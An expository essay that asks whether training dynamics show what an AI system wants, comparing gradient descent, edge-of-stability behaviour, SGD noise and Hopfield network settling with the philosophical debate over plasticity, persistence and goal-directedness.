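# Gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill, and whether training dynamics reveal what an AI system wants

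## Why a ball in a bowl is a problem for theories of goals

A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth until it settles at the bottom, and it returns there if pushed up the side. Since the 1970s, philosophers of biology have used this example to test definitions of a goal, because the marble, like an animal looking for food, ends up in the same place despite what happens to it on the way, yet few people think it wants to be there.

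The example also bears on artificial intelligence. Engineers train neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, by gradient descent, which changes a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. People usually picture gradient descent as a ball rolling downhill. Some people conclude that because training reduces errors or raises scores, the AI system must want few errors or high scores. Whether that inference holds depends on the difference between a process that merely ends in a particular state and one that pursues a goal. Biologists and philosophers were arguing about that difference decades before anyone trained a large network.

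### Plasticity and persistence

In the 1940s engineers were building thermostats, homing missiles that turned when their targets turned, and other machines that seemed to need the language of animal behaviour to describe them. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, tried to find what these machines share with organisms and to describe it without appealing to minds or to future events that cause present ones. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) traces two concepts from this period, plasticity and persistence, through the biologist E. S. Russell (1945) and the theorists Sommerhoff (1950) and Braithwaite (1953) to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Nagel gave them their best-known form in 1961 and returned to them in lectures in 1977.

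Plasticity is the capacity to reach the same end state from different starting points or by different paths. Persistence is the capacity to correct course towards that end state after a deflection. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) uses a falcon as its example. A falcon placed anywhere in a grassy field will make its way to nearby prey, which is plasticity. If the prey bolts or a tree stands in the way, the falcon changes its flight, which is persistence. An observer can check for both without knowing anything about the falcon's brain, and this was much of their appeal.

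The related term equifinality describes only the outcome, which is that a process ends in the same state, or the same set of states, from many different starts. The marble shows equifinality because of how it loses energy. Let *x* be its distance from the bottom and *v* its velocity. Near the bottom, its acceleration is roughly −*kx* − *cv*, where *k* depends on how steeply the bowl curves and *c* on friction. Its energy per unit of mass is ½*v*² + ½*kx*², which changes at the rate −*cv*². The energy therefore never rises, and it falls until the marble is at rest at *x* = 0, the only place where the slope does not set it moving again. This argument doesn't depend on where the marble starts, so the marble is plastic. A push gives it a new position and velocity, and the same argument applies from there, so the marble is also persistent. Both signs follow from the shape of the bowl and some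 friction.

Nagel's own analysis is more formal. It considers a system with several parts that is, as a whole, in a state G. Nagel called a change in the state of one part a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, other parts change in a way that keeps the system in G or brings it back. The wider the range of variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

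Nagel's standard example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays close to 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks, the concentration rises and both rates shift to bring it back down; when the animal sweats, they shift the other way. This simplifies Nagel's account, which itself simplified the physiology. The description fits the blood well, but it also fits a marble in a bowl.

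### The equilibrium problem

An equilibrium system is one that tends towards a steady state and returns to it after a disturbance. *Goal-directed systems and the good* (Bedau, 1992) compares two of them, the regulation of water in the blood and a damped pendulum, which is a bob on a string that loses energy to the air. Wind can knock the bob in any direction, and it still comes to rest at the lowest point of its arc. Both systems have plasticity and persistence, but most people would say that only the first has a goal. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that the blood meets and the pendulum fails.

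Nagel considered accepting that pendulums and marbles have goals, but rejected the idea because equilibrium systems are so common. The label would apply to "well nigh all processes", and the concept of goal-directedness would then pick out nothing in particular and be "superfluous". Bedau adds the case of a thermostat that has slipped out of adjustment and holds a room at 30 degrees. It is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 degrees. If those two signs were enough, 30 degrees would be its goal, and nobody could describe it as failing to reach the right one.

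Nagel and others looked for a further condition, usually about complexity or how independent a system's variables are, that would match verdicts they already held. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that both Nagel and his main opponent, the biologist Ernst Mayr, assumed they knew which processes have goals, a few hard cases aside, and tested their definitions against those judgments. Someone who does not share those judgments need not see the ball in a bowl as a problem.

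The biologist McShea and the philosopher Babcock hold that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some degree (*Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, 2024). They argue that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger physical structure, a "field", that guides it from wherever it happens to be. Gravity guides the ball, and a food gradient guides a bacterium. The bacterium is more goal-directed because it contains further layers of guided parts, while the ball has none. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) makes explicit that plasticity and persistence are typical behaviours of goal-directed things but do not define them. The view does not count everything as goal-directed. A thrown ball that a gust blows off course does not return to its old path, so it lacks persistence.

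This is a reasonable way to use the word "goal", and it is harder for Nagel to reject because he admits that directive organization comes in degrees. But it makes "goal-directed" a much less informative description of any particular system. Even if the marble has a goal to a very small degree, we have no more reason than before to think that it wants anything. McShea and Babcock leave open how far wanting extends beyond animals.

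### What wanting adds

The most widely held account of desire starts from behaviour, as the cyberneticists did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". But a person can crave a mango without trying to get one, because the shop is too far away. So action-based theories define desire in terms of dispositions, meaning what someone would do if nothing stood in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a simple version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about.

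That version counts too many things as desires, as the marble example showed. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but it does not follow that she desires to stutter. Most defenders of the theory therefore add beliefs, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge. If she thinks the fridge is empty she will go to the shop, and if she thinks the shop has closed she may ask a friend. These actions have little in common as bodily movements, but she believes each is a way to get a mango. Which one she takes changes with her beliefs, whereas a stutter does not vary in this way.

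Reflexes fail the same test. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick. The nervous system is organized to produce this response, so Nagel used it as a counterexample to Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program controls it. Such a program controls the reflex, but the reflex does not look goal-directed. Nagel's reason, according to Suppes (2012) in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, is that the reflex lacks persistence. If the shin is held down, the kick fails and the body does not raise the foot some other way.

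The marble is more persistent than the knee but no better at choosing means. If a card stands upright across the bowl, between the marble and the bottom, the marble will come to rest against the card rather than climb a little to get around it. It also has no beliefs that could lead it to take another route, so on the amended theory it has no desires.

The amended version has critics too. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player so nervous that the belief "if I serve like this I will double-fault" itself makes the player serve like that. The player dreads double faults, yet is disposed to do what they believe will bring one about. The case is weaker if "whatever actions" is read literally, because a player who wanted to double-fault would also be ready to hit the ball into the net or over the fence, and this player is not. Other philosophers tie desire to pleasure, judgements of what is good,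 attention or a form of learning. The action-based theory is the natural choice for a first look at AI because it concerns something one can observe, namely how actions vary when the obvious way to an end is closed.

### Three processes in one network

To apply any of this to an AI system, we have to say which process in the system we mean. A very small neural network that moves a cart along a straight track is enough to show the options. There is a lamp somewhere on the track, and the network receives one number, *d*, the distance in metres from the cart to the lamp, which is positive if the lamp is to the right and negative if it is to the left. Two units, A and B, compute *w*₁ × *d* and *w*₂ × *d*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output, *w*₃ × A + *w*₄ × B, is how far the cart moves, again with positive numbers to the right.

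The four *w*'s are the network's weights, the numbers that training changes and that usually stay fixed once the system is in use. Suppose they are 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. If the lamp is 4 metres to the right, A is 4, B is 0 and the cart moves 2 metres right. If the lamp is 6 metres to the left, A is 0, B is 6 and the cart moves 3 metres left. The values of A, B and the output are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. The network's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, which with these weights is "go half the way to the lamp". In a chatbot, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and there are billions of weights.

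Training sets the weights. Suppose *w*₃ starts at 0.2 and the engineers have a list of situations with the correct move for each. When the lamp is 4 metres to the right, the cart moves 0.8 metres, but the correct move is 2 metres. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on such data. If the loss is the squared error, it is 1.44 here. Raising *w*₃ to 0.3 lowers it to 0.64. Training makes a great many changes like this. If the engineers have no list of correct moves, they can use reinforcement learning. The cart moves, and a scoring rule gives the move a number called the reward, say 1 if the cart ends up nearer the lamp and 0 if it does not. Training then changes the weights so that moves with high rewards become more frequent. Loss and reward are both training signals.

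Three things can now change, at different times.

| Process | What changes | When | What stays fixed | In the cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | Over many examples, usually before use | The rule that computes loss or reward | *w*₃ climbs from 0.2 towards 0.5 |
| Settling | The activations | During a single computation | The weights | Does not occur: each unit computes once |
| Acting | The surroundings | Over many computations, in use | Usually the weights | The distance to the lamp shrinks: 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |

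To settle, a network needs a different design, in which its units feed their outputs back to one another and recompute until the numbers stop changing. Such networks can reach the same final pattern from many starting patterns.

Each of the three can behave like the marble. If *w*₃ is raised to 0.9 in the middle of training, further training will bring it back down. A network that settles may reach the same pattern even after some of its activations are scrambled. Wherever the cart starts on the track, and even if the lamp moves while the cart is on its way, the remaining distance still halves with every step. Training also illustrates why the definition of equifinality allows a set of end states, because weights of *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₃ = 0.25 give exactly the same policy as 1 and 0.5, and a training run may stop at either pair.

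But the end states differ, since low loss is a relation between the weights and a list of correct moves, while the lamp is an object on a track. The system also returns to them under different conditions. Suppose a fault sets *w*₃ to 0.9 after training has ended, so nothing corrects the weight. With the lamp 4 metres to the right, the cart moves 3.6 metres instead of 2, and the loss for that example would be 2.56, worse than at the start of training. Yet the cart gets to the lamp sooner than before. Its tendency towards the lamp is as strong as ever, even though the system no longer tends towards low loss.

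The sentence "the AI wants X" is unclear unless we know which process it describes. If it describes training, X would be something like low loss or high reward. If it describes settling, X would be a pattern of activations. If it describes the policy at work, X would be a state of the world that the system's actions bring about, and would still bring about, by other means if necessary, when something got in the way. For the same system, X could be different under each reading, or there could be no X under any of them.

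## Gradient descent in training and how far it resembles a rolling ball

In training, a program works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process.

### The update rule and gradient flow

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. If *w* stands for the whole list of weights and ∇*L*(*w*) for the gradient, one step of gradient descent is

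new weights = old weights − step size × gradient, or *w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*w*ₜ).

Engineers choose the step size *η*, also called the learning rate. The minus sign makes each weight move downhill. A weight moves farther where the slope is steeper and does not move where the slope is zero.

As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the path approaches a smooth curve called the gradient flow, along which the weights have velocity −∇*L*(*w*). The loss changes at a rate found by multiplying each weight's slope by its velocity and adding the results. Each velocity is minus the slope, so the sum is −|∇*L*(*w*)|², minus the squared length of the gradient. A square is never negative, so the loss never rises, and it stops falling only where every slope is zero.

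The same argument, with energy in place of loss, explains why a marble comes to rest in a bowl. Gradient flow is therefore literally an equilibrium-seeking process. But the weights don't necessarily reach the lowest point. They can stop in a shallow dip with a deeper one nearby, or at a saddle, which is flat but slopes down on two sides. A loss such as *e*⁻ʷ has no lowest point and keeps falling as *w* grows. A landscape with several dips also has several basins of attraction, each of which is the set of starting states that lead to a given end state.

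If a network has a single weight *w* and the loss is *L*(*w*) = (*w* − 3)²/2, the slope is *w* − 3. With a step size of 0.5, each step therefore halves the distance between *w* and 3.

| Step | Start at 0 | Start at 10 | Start at 0, moved to −5 after step 3 | Start at 0, step size 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.75 | 2.25 | −3.75 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 3.875 | 2.625, then −5 | 13.125 |
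| 4 | 2.813 | 3.438 | −1 | −12.188 |
| 5 | 2.906 | 3.219 | 1 | 25.781 |

The runs from 0 and from 10 show plasticity because they approach the same value. The run disturbed after the third step shows persistence because it turns back towards 3. Nagel and others proposed plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, and by those two signs this calculation is as goal-directed as a marble.

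In the last column, the calculation fails. Each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − *η*. If *η* is between 1 and 2, the weight jumps past 3 every time but lands closer. At exactly 2 it jumps between 0 and 6 forever, and above 2 each jump is longer than the last. A marble released on the side of a bowl can't keep moving farther from the bottom like this, because it never climbs higher than its starting point, and neither can gradient flow. Gradient descent can because its steps have finite length, so whether training returns to low loss depends on the engineers' choice of *η* as well as on the shape of the landscape.

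### What the ball is

In the landscape picture, each weight has its own horizontal direction, and the height is the loss. The ball's position is the complete list of weights. The network for the cart described earlier has four weights, and raising *w*₃ from 0.2 to 0.3 gives a slightly different network at a lower point. The landscape doesn't include the lamp or the track, but the list of correct moves determines the height of each point.

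*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained in 80,957 steps. Gensyn published a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, about 800 in all. Each copy is a complete language model that anyone can run, and each is a single point on the landscape. Answering a user's questions does not change a model's weights, so the model stays at the same point.

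Textbooks tend to compare gradient descent to a person on a slope rather than a rolling ball. In *The Mountain in the Machine*, Kellogg (2021) studied the stories that machine learning teachers tell about gradient descent and gradient ascent, which differ only by a minus sign. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook compares the method to looking for the top of Everest in thick fog while suffering from amnesia. Kelleher's introduction describes a hiker on a hillside when fog comes down. Domingos asks the reader to imagine being kidnapped, blindfolded and left in the Himalayas. Kellogg observes that in all of these, a lone protagonist with a clear objective stands in for the model.

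Gradient descent is older than the comparison to a hiker. Kellogg traces the method to Cauchy, who published it in 1847 as a way to approximate the orbits of stars. In the 1870s Maxwell sculpted a clay surface to show how the energy, entropy and volume of a substance are related, but nothing moved across it. Biologists introduced the idea of movement across a surface. Sewall Wright in 1932 described species climbing towards peaks of fitness, and Waddington in 1940 compared the development of an organism to a marble or stream running down a furrowed slope. Haskell Curry, who worked on aiming guns at aircraft, described the gradient method in terms of valleys and steps in 1944. The earliest version of the hiker comparison Kellogg found with all the familiar parts, including the fog, is in a 1962 paper on aircraft control by Walter Denham and Arthur Bryson, who had climbed in the Rocky Mountains.

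Kellogg is interested in what the story of the hiker in fog owes to the culture of mountaineering. The story also makes it easy to attribute desires to the wrong thing. The hiker keeps stepping downhill because they want to get home, and because the hiker stands for the model, the model seems to have that wish too. But the update rule is a subtraction, and explaining it doesn't require a wish. If anything in training corresponds to the hiker, it is the training program, which measures the slope and takes the step, while the weights correspond to the hiker's position.

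Another difference is that gravity always acts on the marble, but the slope affects the weights only while the training program runs.

### Inertia

A marble speeds up as it rolls and overshoots the bottom. Plain gradient descent has no inertia, since each step depends only on the slope at the current position. It corresponds to a marble in thick syrup. At displacement *x* from the bottom and velocity *v*, the marble's acceleration is −*kx* − *cv*. If the friction *c* is very large, the two terms nearly cancel, leaving a velocity of about −(*k*/*c*)*x*. This velocity is proportional to the slope, and the marble creeps to the bottom without passing it.

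Engineers often add inertia because it carries the weights across flat stretches and evens out erratic slopes. In a simple version of momentum, the program stores a velocity for each weight. At every step it keeps a fraction *β* of the old velocity, subtracts the slope, and moves the weight by the step size times the result. With *β* = 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, the single weight that starts at 0 moves to 1.5, 3, 3.75, 3.75, 3.375, 3 and 2.81. It reaches 3, where the slope is zero, on the second step, but its stored velocity carries it past that point, as a marble's would.

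Gensyn trained OPEN-1B with AdamW, which has momentum (*β* = 0.9) but is otherwise less like a ball. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's recent slopes have been. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the size of a step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on how steep the slope is. AdamW also shrinks most weights slightly towards zero at every step. This shrinking, called weight decay, is not part of the slope of the loss. In OPEN-1B, some groups of weights stopped growing about a third of the way through training, when the decay began to outweigh the gradient.

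Large runs also do not always recover from disturbances unaided, and some of their persistence comes from the work of engineers who have seen training fail. In one early attempt at OPEN-1B, a set of trainable rounding scales drifted steadily until the gradients in part of the network grew past 1,000. In the final run, the typical value for the whole network was about 0.13. The engineers fixed the drift by computing the scales from the weights instead of training them. In the final run, the program also shortened any gradient longer than 1 and skipped five steps whenever the length exceeded 5, which happened twice.

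### The edge of stability

In the one-weight example, the loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere. If the curvature is *S* instead, so that the loss is ½*S*(*w* − 3)², each step multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − *ηS*, and the weight diverges when *S* is larger than 2/*η*. A network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and researchers call the largest one the sharpness. Traditional proofs that training works assume that the sharpness stays below 2/*η*.

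Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show a typical run in which the sharpness does not stay below the threshold. They trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose, for reasons that nobody has fully explained, and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then swung back and forth in the sharpest direction, further each time, until the loss went up. But the run did not diverge. The sharpness dropped below 200, the swings died down, and the sharpness began to climb again. For the rest of training it hovered near 200, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased overall. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

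A loss with only two weights shows why the swings bring the sharpness down. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) = ½*yx*² − *εy*, where *ε* is a small positive number. This is a valley whose floor lies along *x* = 0 and slopes gently down towards larger *y*. The curvature across the valley is *y*, so the walls get steeper in the same direction. With a step size of 0.3, the threshold is about 6.7, and gradient descent follows the floor downhill until *y* passes that value. At *y* = 7, each step multiplies *x* by 1 − 0.3 × 7 = −1.1, so the weights cross the valley and land 10 per cent further from the floor on the other side. The slope in the *y* direction is ½*x*² − *ε*, which is negative while *x* is tiny, so *y* keeps growing. Once the swings are large enough that *x*² exceeds 2*ε*, the slope is positive and *y* starts to fall, which moves the weights back to where the valley is wider. At *y* = 6 the multiplier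 is −0.8, and the swings shrink.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, discusses this valley and adds two terms to make it behave more like a real network. One gradually damps the rise and fall of the sharpness.

Cohen and colleagues found that the motion becomes simple again when the swings are averaged out. The averaged path, which they call the central flow, is close to a gradient flow that cannot enter the region where the sharpness exceeds 2/*η*. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the swings add to it to produce the jagged loss that engineers record. In their experiments, the central flow accurately predicted the long-run course of training for several kinds of network. The averaged path therefore still partly resembles that of a ball rolling downhill, but a boundary that depends on the step size limits where it can go.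 Ordinary gradient flow has no step size and takes a different path.

Unlike a marble, which can stop anywhere along a level valley floor, gradient descent may be able to settle on only one of two equally good networks, depending on the step size. In the cart, *w*₁ = 1 with *w*₃ = 0.5 gives the same policy as *w*₁ = 2 with *w*₃ = 0.25, and the loss is zero for both. For the example with the lamp 4 metres to the right, the sharpness is 40 at the first pair and 130 at the second. With a step size of 0.02 the threshold is 100, so gradient descent can come to rest at the first pair, but at the second any small disturbance would grow.

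Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal reasoning and supported it with experiments. Two papers from 2026 try to explain why it works. Berthier assumes a landscape made of a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative size *ε*, and finds three timescales. The weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over roughly 1/√*ε* steps, and the drift along the valley takes roughly 1/*ε* steps. If *ε* is 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As *ε* shrinks, the path approaches the central flow. Berthier says that the derivation is formal, not a proof, and that the prediction fails in some artificial examples.

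*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes the motion by its centre and by the direction and size of the swings. In this model the swings grow at a rate proportional to the sharpness minus 2/*η*, and shrink when that difference is negative. The sharpness stays near 2/*η* without Marion assuming it, because the swings and the sharpness act on each other, much as a thermostat and the temperature of a room do.

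Judged by plasticity and persistence, a sharpness of 2/*η* is as good a candidate for the goal of training as low loss, because runs reach it from many starting points (plasticity) and return to it after a deviation (persistence). Yet engineers who choose a step size of 0.01 are not trying to obtain a sharpness of 200, and few of them would say that the network wants one.

### Noise and circulating motion

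The central-flow experiments computed the gradient from all the training data at every step. This takes too much computation with large datasets, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. The measured slope is then accurate only on average, with some error at any particular step.

Suppose the one-weight network has two training examples, with losses (*w* − 2)²/2 and (*w* − 4)²/2. The average loss is lowest at 3, but if the program picks one example at random for each step, the weight cannot stay there. From 3, with a step size of 0.5, a step on the first example moves the weight to 2.5. If the program then picks the second example twice and the first once, in that order, the weight moves to 3.25, 3.625 and 2.81. If both losses were lowest at 3, the noise would vanish there and the weight would come to rest.

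Dust in water jitters in a similar way. If the random kicks are equally strong in every direction and at every place, the weights behave like a system at a fixed temperature, which is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, at least when steps are small. The weights spend most of their time where the loss is low, and over a long period they move from any state A to any state B as often as from B to A. Physicists call this balance equilibrium. A system can be in equilibrium while still moving, as a marble would be if someone kept shaking it gently.

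The random kicks in real training are much stronger in some directions than in others. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, measured them in several small image classifiers and found that nearly all the noise was confined to between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the possible directions. They argued that under such noise the weights tend to travel round closed loops. The downhill pull and the spreading effect of the noise no longer cancel at each place, so a steady current remains, like water in a stirred cup that keeps going round while its level stays the same.

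To look for the loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a very small network on 7-by-7-pixel images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data and discarded the first 1,000. Purely random jitter would contain all frequencies equally, but they found extra motion at low frequencies, and the weights' positions stayed correlated over long intervals. This is evidence against simple jitter, but weaker evidence for loops, since the spectrum had no sharp peaks. The proof also assumes that the leftover force has no sources or sinks, and the loops follow largely from that assumption.

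*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) later found related behaviour in a bigger network. It derived the currents exactly for linear regression, then checked the predictions on ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet dataset. The network's weights kept moving long after its performance had stopped improving, and the distance they covered grew as a power of the number of steps. Huang and Deng review this literature in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) and conclude that the weights can keep circulating after the loss has levelled off. They recommend giving up the picture of training as climbing a fixed mountain, and note that most of the rigorous results rely on an approximation that holds for small steps. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes all training algorithms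 for AI systems as far from equilibrium.

Whether the weights stop moving depends on the data as well as the algorithm. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) analyses simplified networks that only multiply matrices. When the target answers contained no random errors, the noise in the weight updates died away as the network learned and the weights stopped where gradient flow would have stopped, but random errors in the answers kept the weights fluctuating. The analysis assumes a special arrangement of the weights, though experiments without it gave similar results. Text is closer to the noisy case, because the same opening words can continue in many ways and no setting of the weights predicts them all perfectly.

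Even the claim that training tends towards low loss needs qualifying when there is noise. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, proved that, if the noise never vanishes and some technical conditions hold, the weights eventually spend almost all their time near the minimum of a quantity called energy. This energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so its minimum need not be the point of lowest loss, and training may in the long run minimize a quantity that no engineer specified. The result is compatible with circulating currents, since it concerns how much time the weights spend in each region, not the routes they take between them.

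### Whether language models reach the bottom

All of this concerns training that goes on for long enough, but the training of large language models often stops well before that. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It had set that total in advance and planned for the learning rate to decline until training reached it. Training used only 89 per cent of the available data and repeated no document.

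The loss was still falling when training ended. On text kept out of training, it fell from 2.70 after 100 billion tokens to 2.63 after 200 billion, 2.60 after 300 billion and 2.58 at the end. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a curve in which the loss is proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.05, so each doubling of the data lowers it by about 3.4 per cent. They could not identify any floor that the loss was approaching. OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, was trained on ten times as much data and scored higher on average across a set of standard tests. OPEN-1B is small by current standards, but other models show a similar slow decline. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found that models of several sizes improve quickly at first, slow down abruptly, and then follow a similar curve of steadily diminishing gains.

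The gradient can grow towards the end of a long training run, whereas a marble about to come to rest is on nearly level ground. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) shows a language model with 120 million weights whose gradient more than doubled in length towards the end. He traces the increase to an unintended interaction between weight decay, the declining learning rate and layers that rescale the network's activations, and changing the weight decay removed it. The length of the gradient is therefore a poor guide to how close a network is to the bottom.

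Engineers who train a model repeatedly on a small dataset have a reason to stop early, because they want it to predict new text well and too many passes over the same text make it worse at that. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports language-model experiments in which the loss on held-out text fell to a minimum and then rose. The best number of passes dropped from 21 for the smallest model to 6 for the largest.

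## Hopfield networks and settling into a stored pattern

Gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill. In some networks, the activations also move downhill, but on a different landscape and with the weights fixed. The classic example is the Hopfield network, a model of memory named after the physicist John Hopfield.

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that returns a whole item when given part of it. Hopfield's example was the reference for a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. An ideal memory would produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and even from the misspelling "Vannier". Hopfield pointed out that some physical systems already do something similar. A particle that loses energy to friction in a landscape with two valleys comes to rest at the bottom of one of them, and if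 it starts near a bottom, it settles there. If the bottoms represent stored items and the starting position represents partial information, the particle's motion fills in the rest. To build a memory this way, an engineer needs a system with many resting points and a way to choose where they are.

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, mentions two precedents for the idea, a model of magnets from 1920 and work by Amari from 1972 that Hopfield did not know about.

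### The network and its energy

A Hopfield network has *N* units. Each unit *i* has a value *s*ᵢ of either +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the algebra simpler.) A connection with weight *w*ᵢⱼ links each pair of units. The weight is the same in both directions, so *w*ᵢⱼ = *w*ⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself. The state of the network is the list of all its units' values.

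Units update one at a time, in random order. An update of unit *i* starts with a weighted sum of the other units' values:

*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ.

The unit's value becomes +1 if the sum is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. A positive weight therefore pushes two units towards the same value, and a negative weight pushes them towards opposite values.

The energy function assigns a number to each state:

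*E* = −½ Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ.

The ½ is there because the sum counts every pair twice. A pair lowers the energy if the product of its two values has the same sign as their weight, and raises it if the signs differ. The term "energy" comes from the physics of magnets and does not refer to the electricity a computer uses to run the network.

No update can raise this energy. When unit *i* updates, only the terms that contain *s*ᵢ can change, and because the weights are symmetric, those terms add up to −*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. If the unit flips, their sum becomes +*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, so the energy changes by 2*s*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. A unit flips only when its current value and *h*ᵢ have opposite signs, so this change is negative. If the unit does not flip, the energy stays the same.

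Every flip lowers the energy, so the network can never return to a state it has left. Since it has only 2ᴺ possible states, it must eventually stop, at a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. This argument has the same form as the ones for the marble and for gradient flow.

### Four units and one memory

A network of four units can store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) if each weight is the product of the stored values of the two units it connects. Then *w*₁₂ = 1 × 1 = 1 and *w*₃₄ = (−1) × (−1) = 1, while the other four weights are −1.

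Now start the network at (1, 1, −1, 1), which is the stored pattern with the wrong value in unit 4. The three pairs among units 1, 2 and 3 fit their weights and the three pairs that include unit 4 do not, so the energy is 0. The sum for unit 4 is

*h*₄ = (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3.

Unit 4 therefore flips to −1. The energy changes by 2 × 1 × (−3) = −6, and the network is now in the stored pattern with an energy of −6. Units 1, 2 and 3 start with sums of 1, 1 and −1, which match their values, so updating any of them before unit 4 changes nothing.

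The inverted pattern, (−1, −1, 1, 1), also has an energy of −6, because energy depends only on products of two values, and changing the sign of every value leaves those products unchanged. The network can therefore settle into a state that nobody meant to store and that is exactly as stable as the stored pattern.

With four units there are only 16 states, so we can list where each of them leads.

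| Units that match the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −6 | Already at the stored pattern |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | The stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | Either pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The inverted pattern |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | Already at the inverted pattern |

The six states in the middle row lie on a ridge between two valleys. In each of them, every unit's sum has the opposite sign to its value, so whichever unit updates first will flip. The network then goes on to the stored pattern if that unit's value was wrong, or to the inverted pattern if it was right.

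### Storing and recalling

Storing and recalling are separate processes. Storing sets the weights, which fix the energy of all 16 states. Recall then moves the network from one state to another without changing the weights. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes the same division in a wide range of newer models, where learning shapes an energy landscape and inference then uses it.

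During recall, the ball's position is a list of unit values instead of weights, and its height is the energy instead of the loss. Storing another pattern changes the shape of the ground without changing the ball's position.

To store several patterns, an engineer works out the products for each pattern and adds them pair by pair. The rule resembles a proposal by the psychologist Donald Hebb that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Suppose we add (1, −1, 1, −1) to the network above. Four of the six weights cancel to zero, leaving *w*₁₄ = −2 and *w*₂₃ = −2. Both patterns are resting states with an energy of −4. But the new weights have changed the energy landscape, so the same update rule no longer reliably repairs (1, 1, −1, 1). Units 1 and 4 now both have sums of −2. If unit 4 updates first, the network recovers the first pattern. If unit 1 updates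 first, the network ends at (−1, 1, −1, 1), the inverse of the second pattern.

### Basins, spurious states and capacity

In larger networks, basins of attraction vary a lot in size. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with five random patterns each, which gave ten intended resting states, counting each pattern's inverse. From random starts, about 85 per cent of trials ended in one of the ten, 5 per cent ended very close to one, and 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Trials ended in some of the ten up to 20 times as often as in others. When he started the network from a stored pattern with at most five units changed, it reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. With twelve units changed, it did so only 20 per cent of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance.

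Resting states that nobody stored are called spurious states. They include the inverted patterns and also mixtures, in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of three stored patterns. If the patterns are random, a mixture matches each of the three in about three-quarters of the units. The three patterns then push on every unit with roughly equal strength, so each unit keeps its majority value and the mixture is stable. A third kind of spurious state resembles none of the stored patterns.

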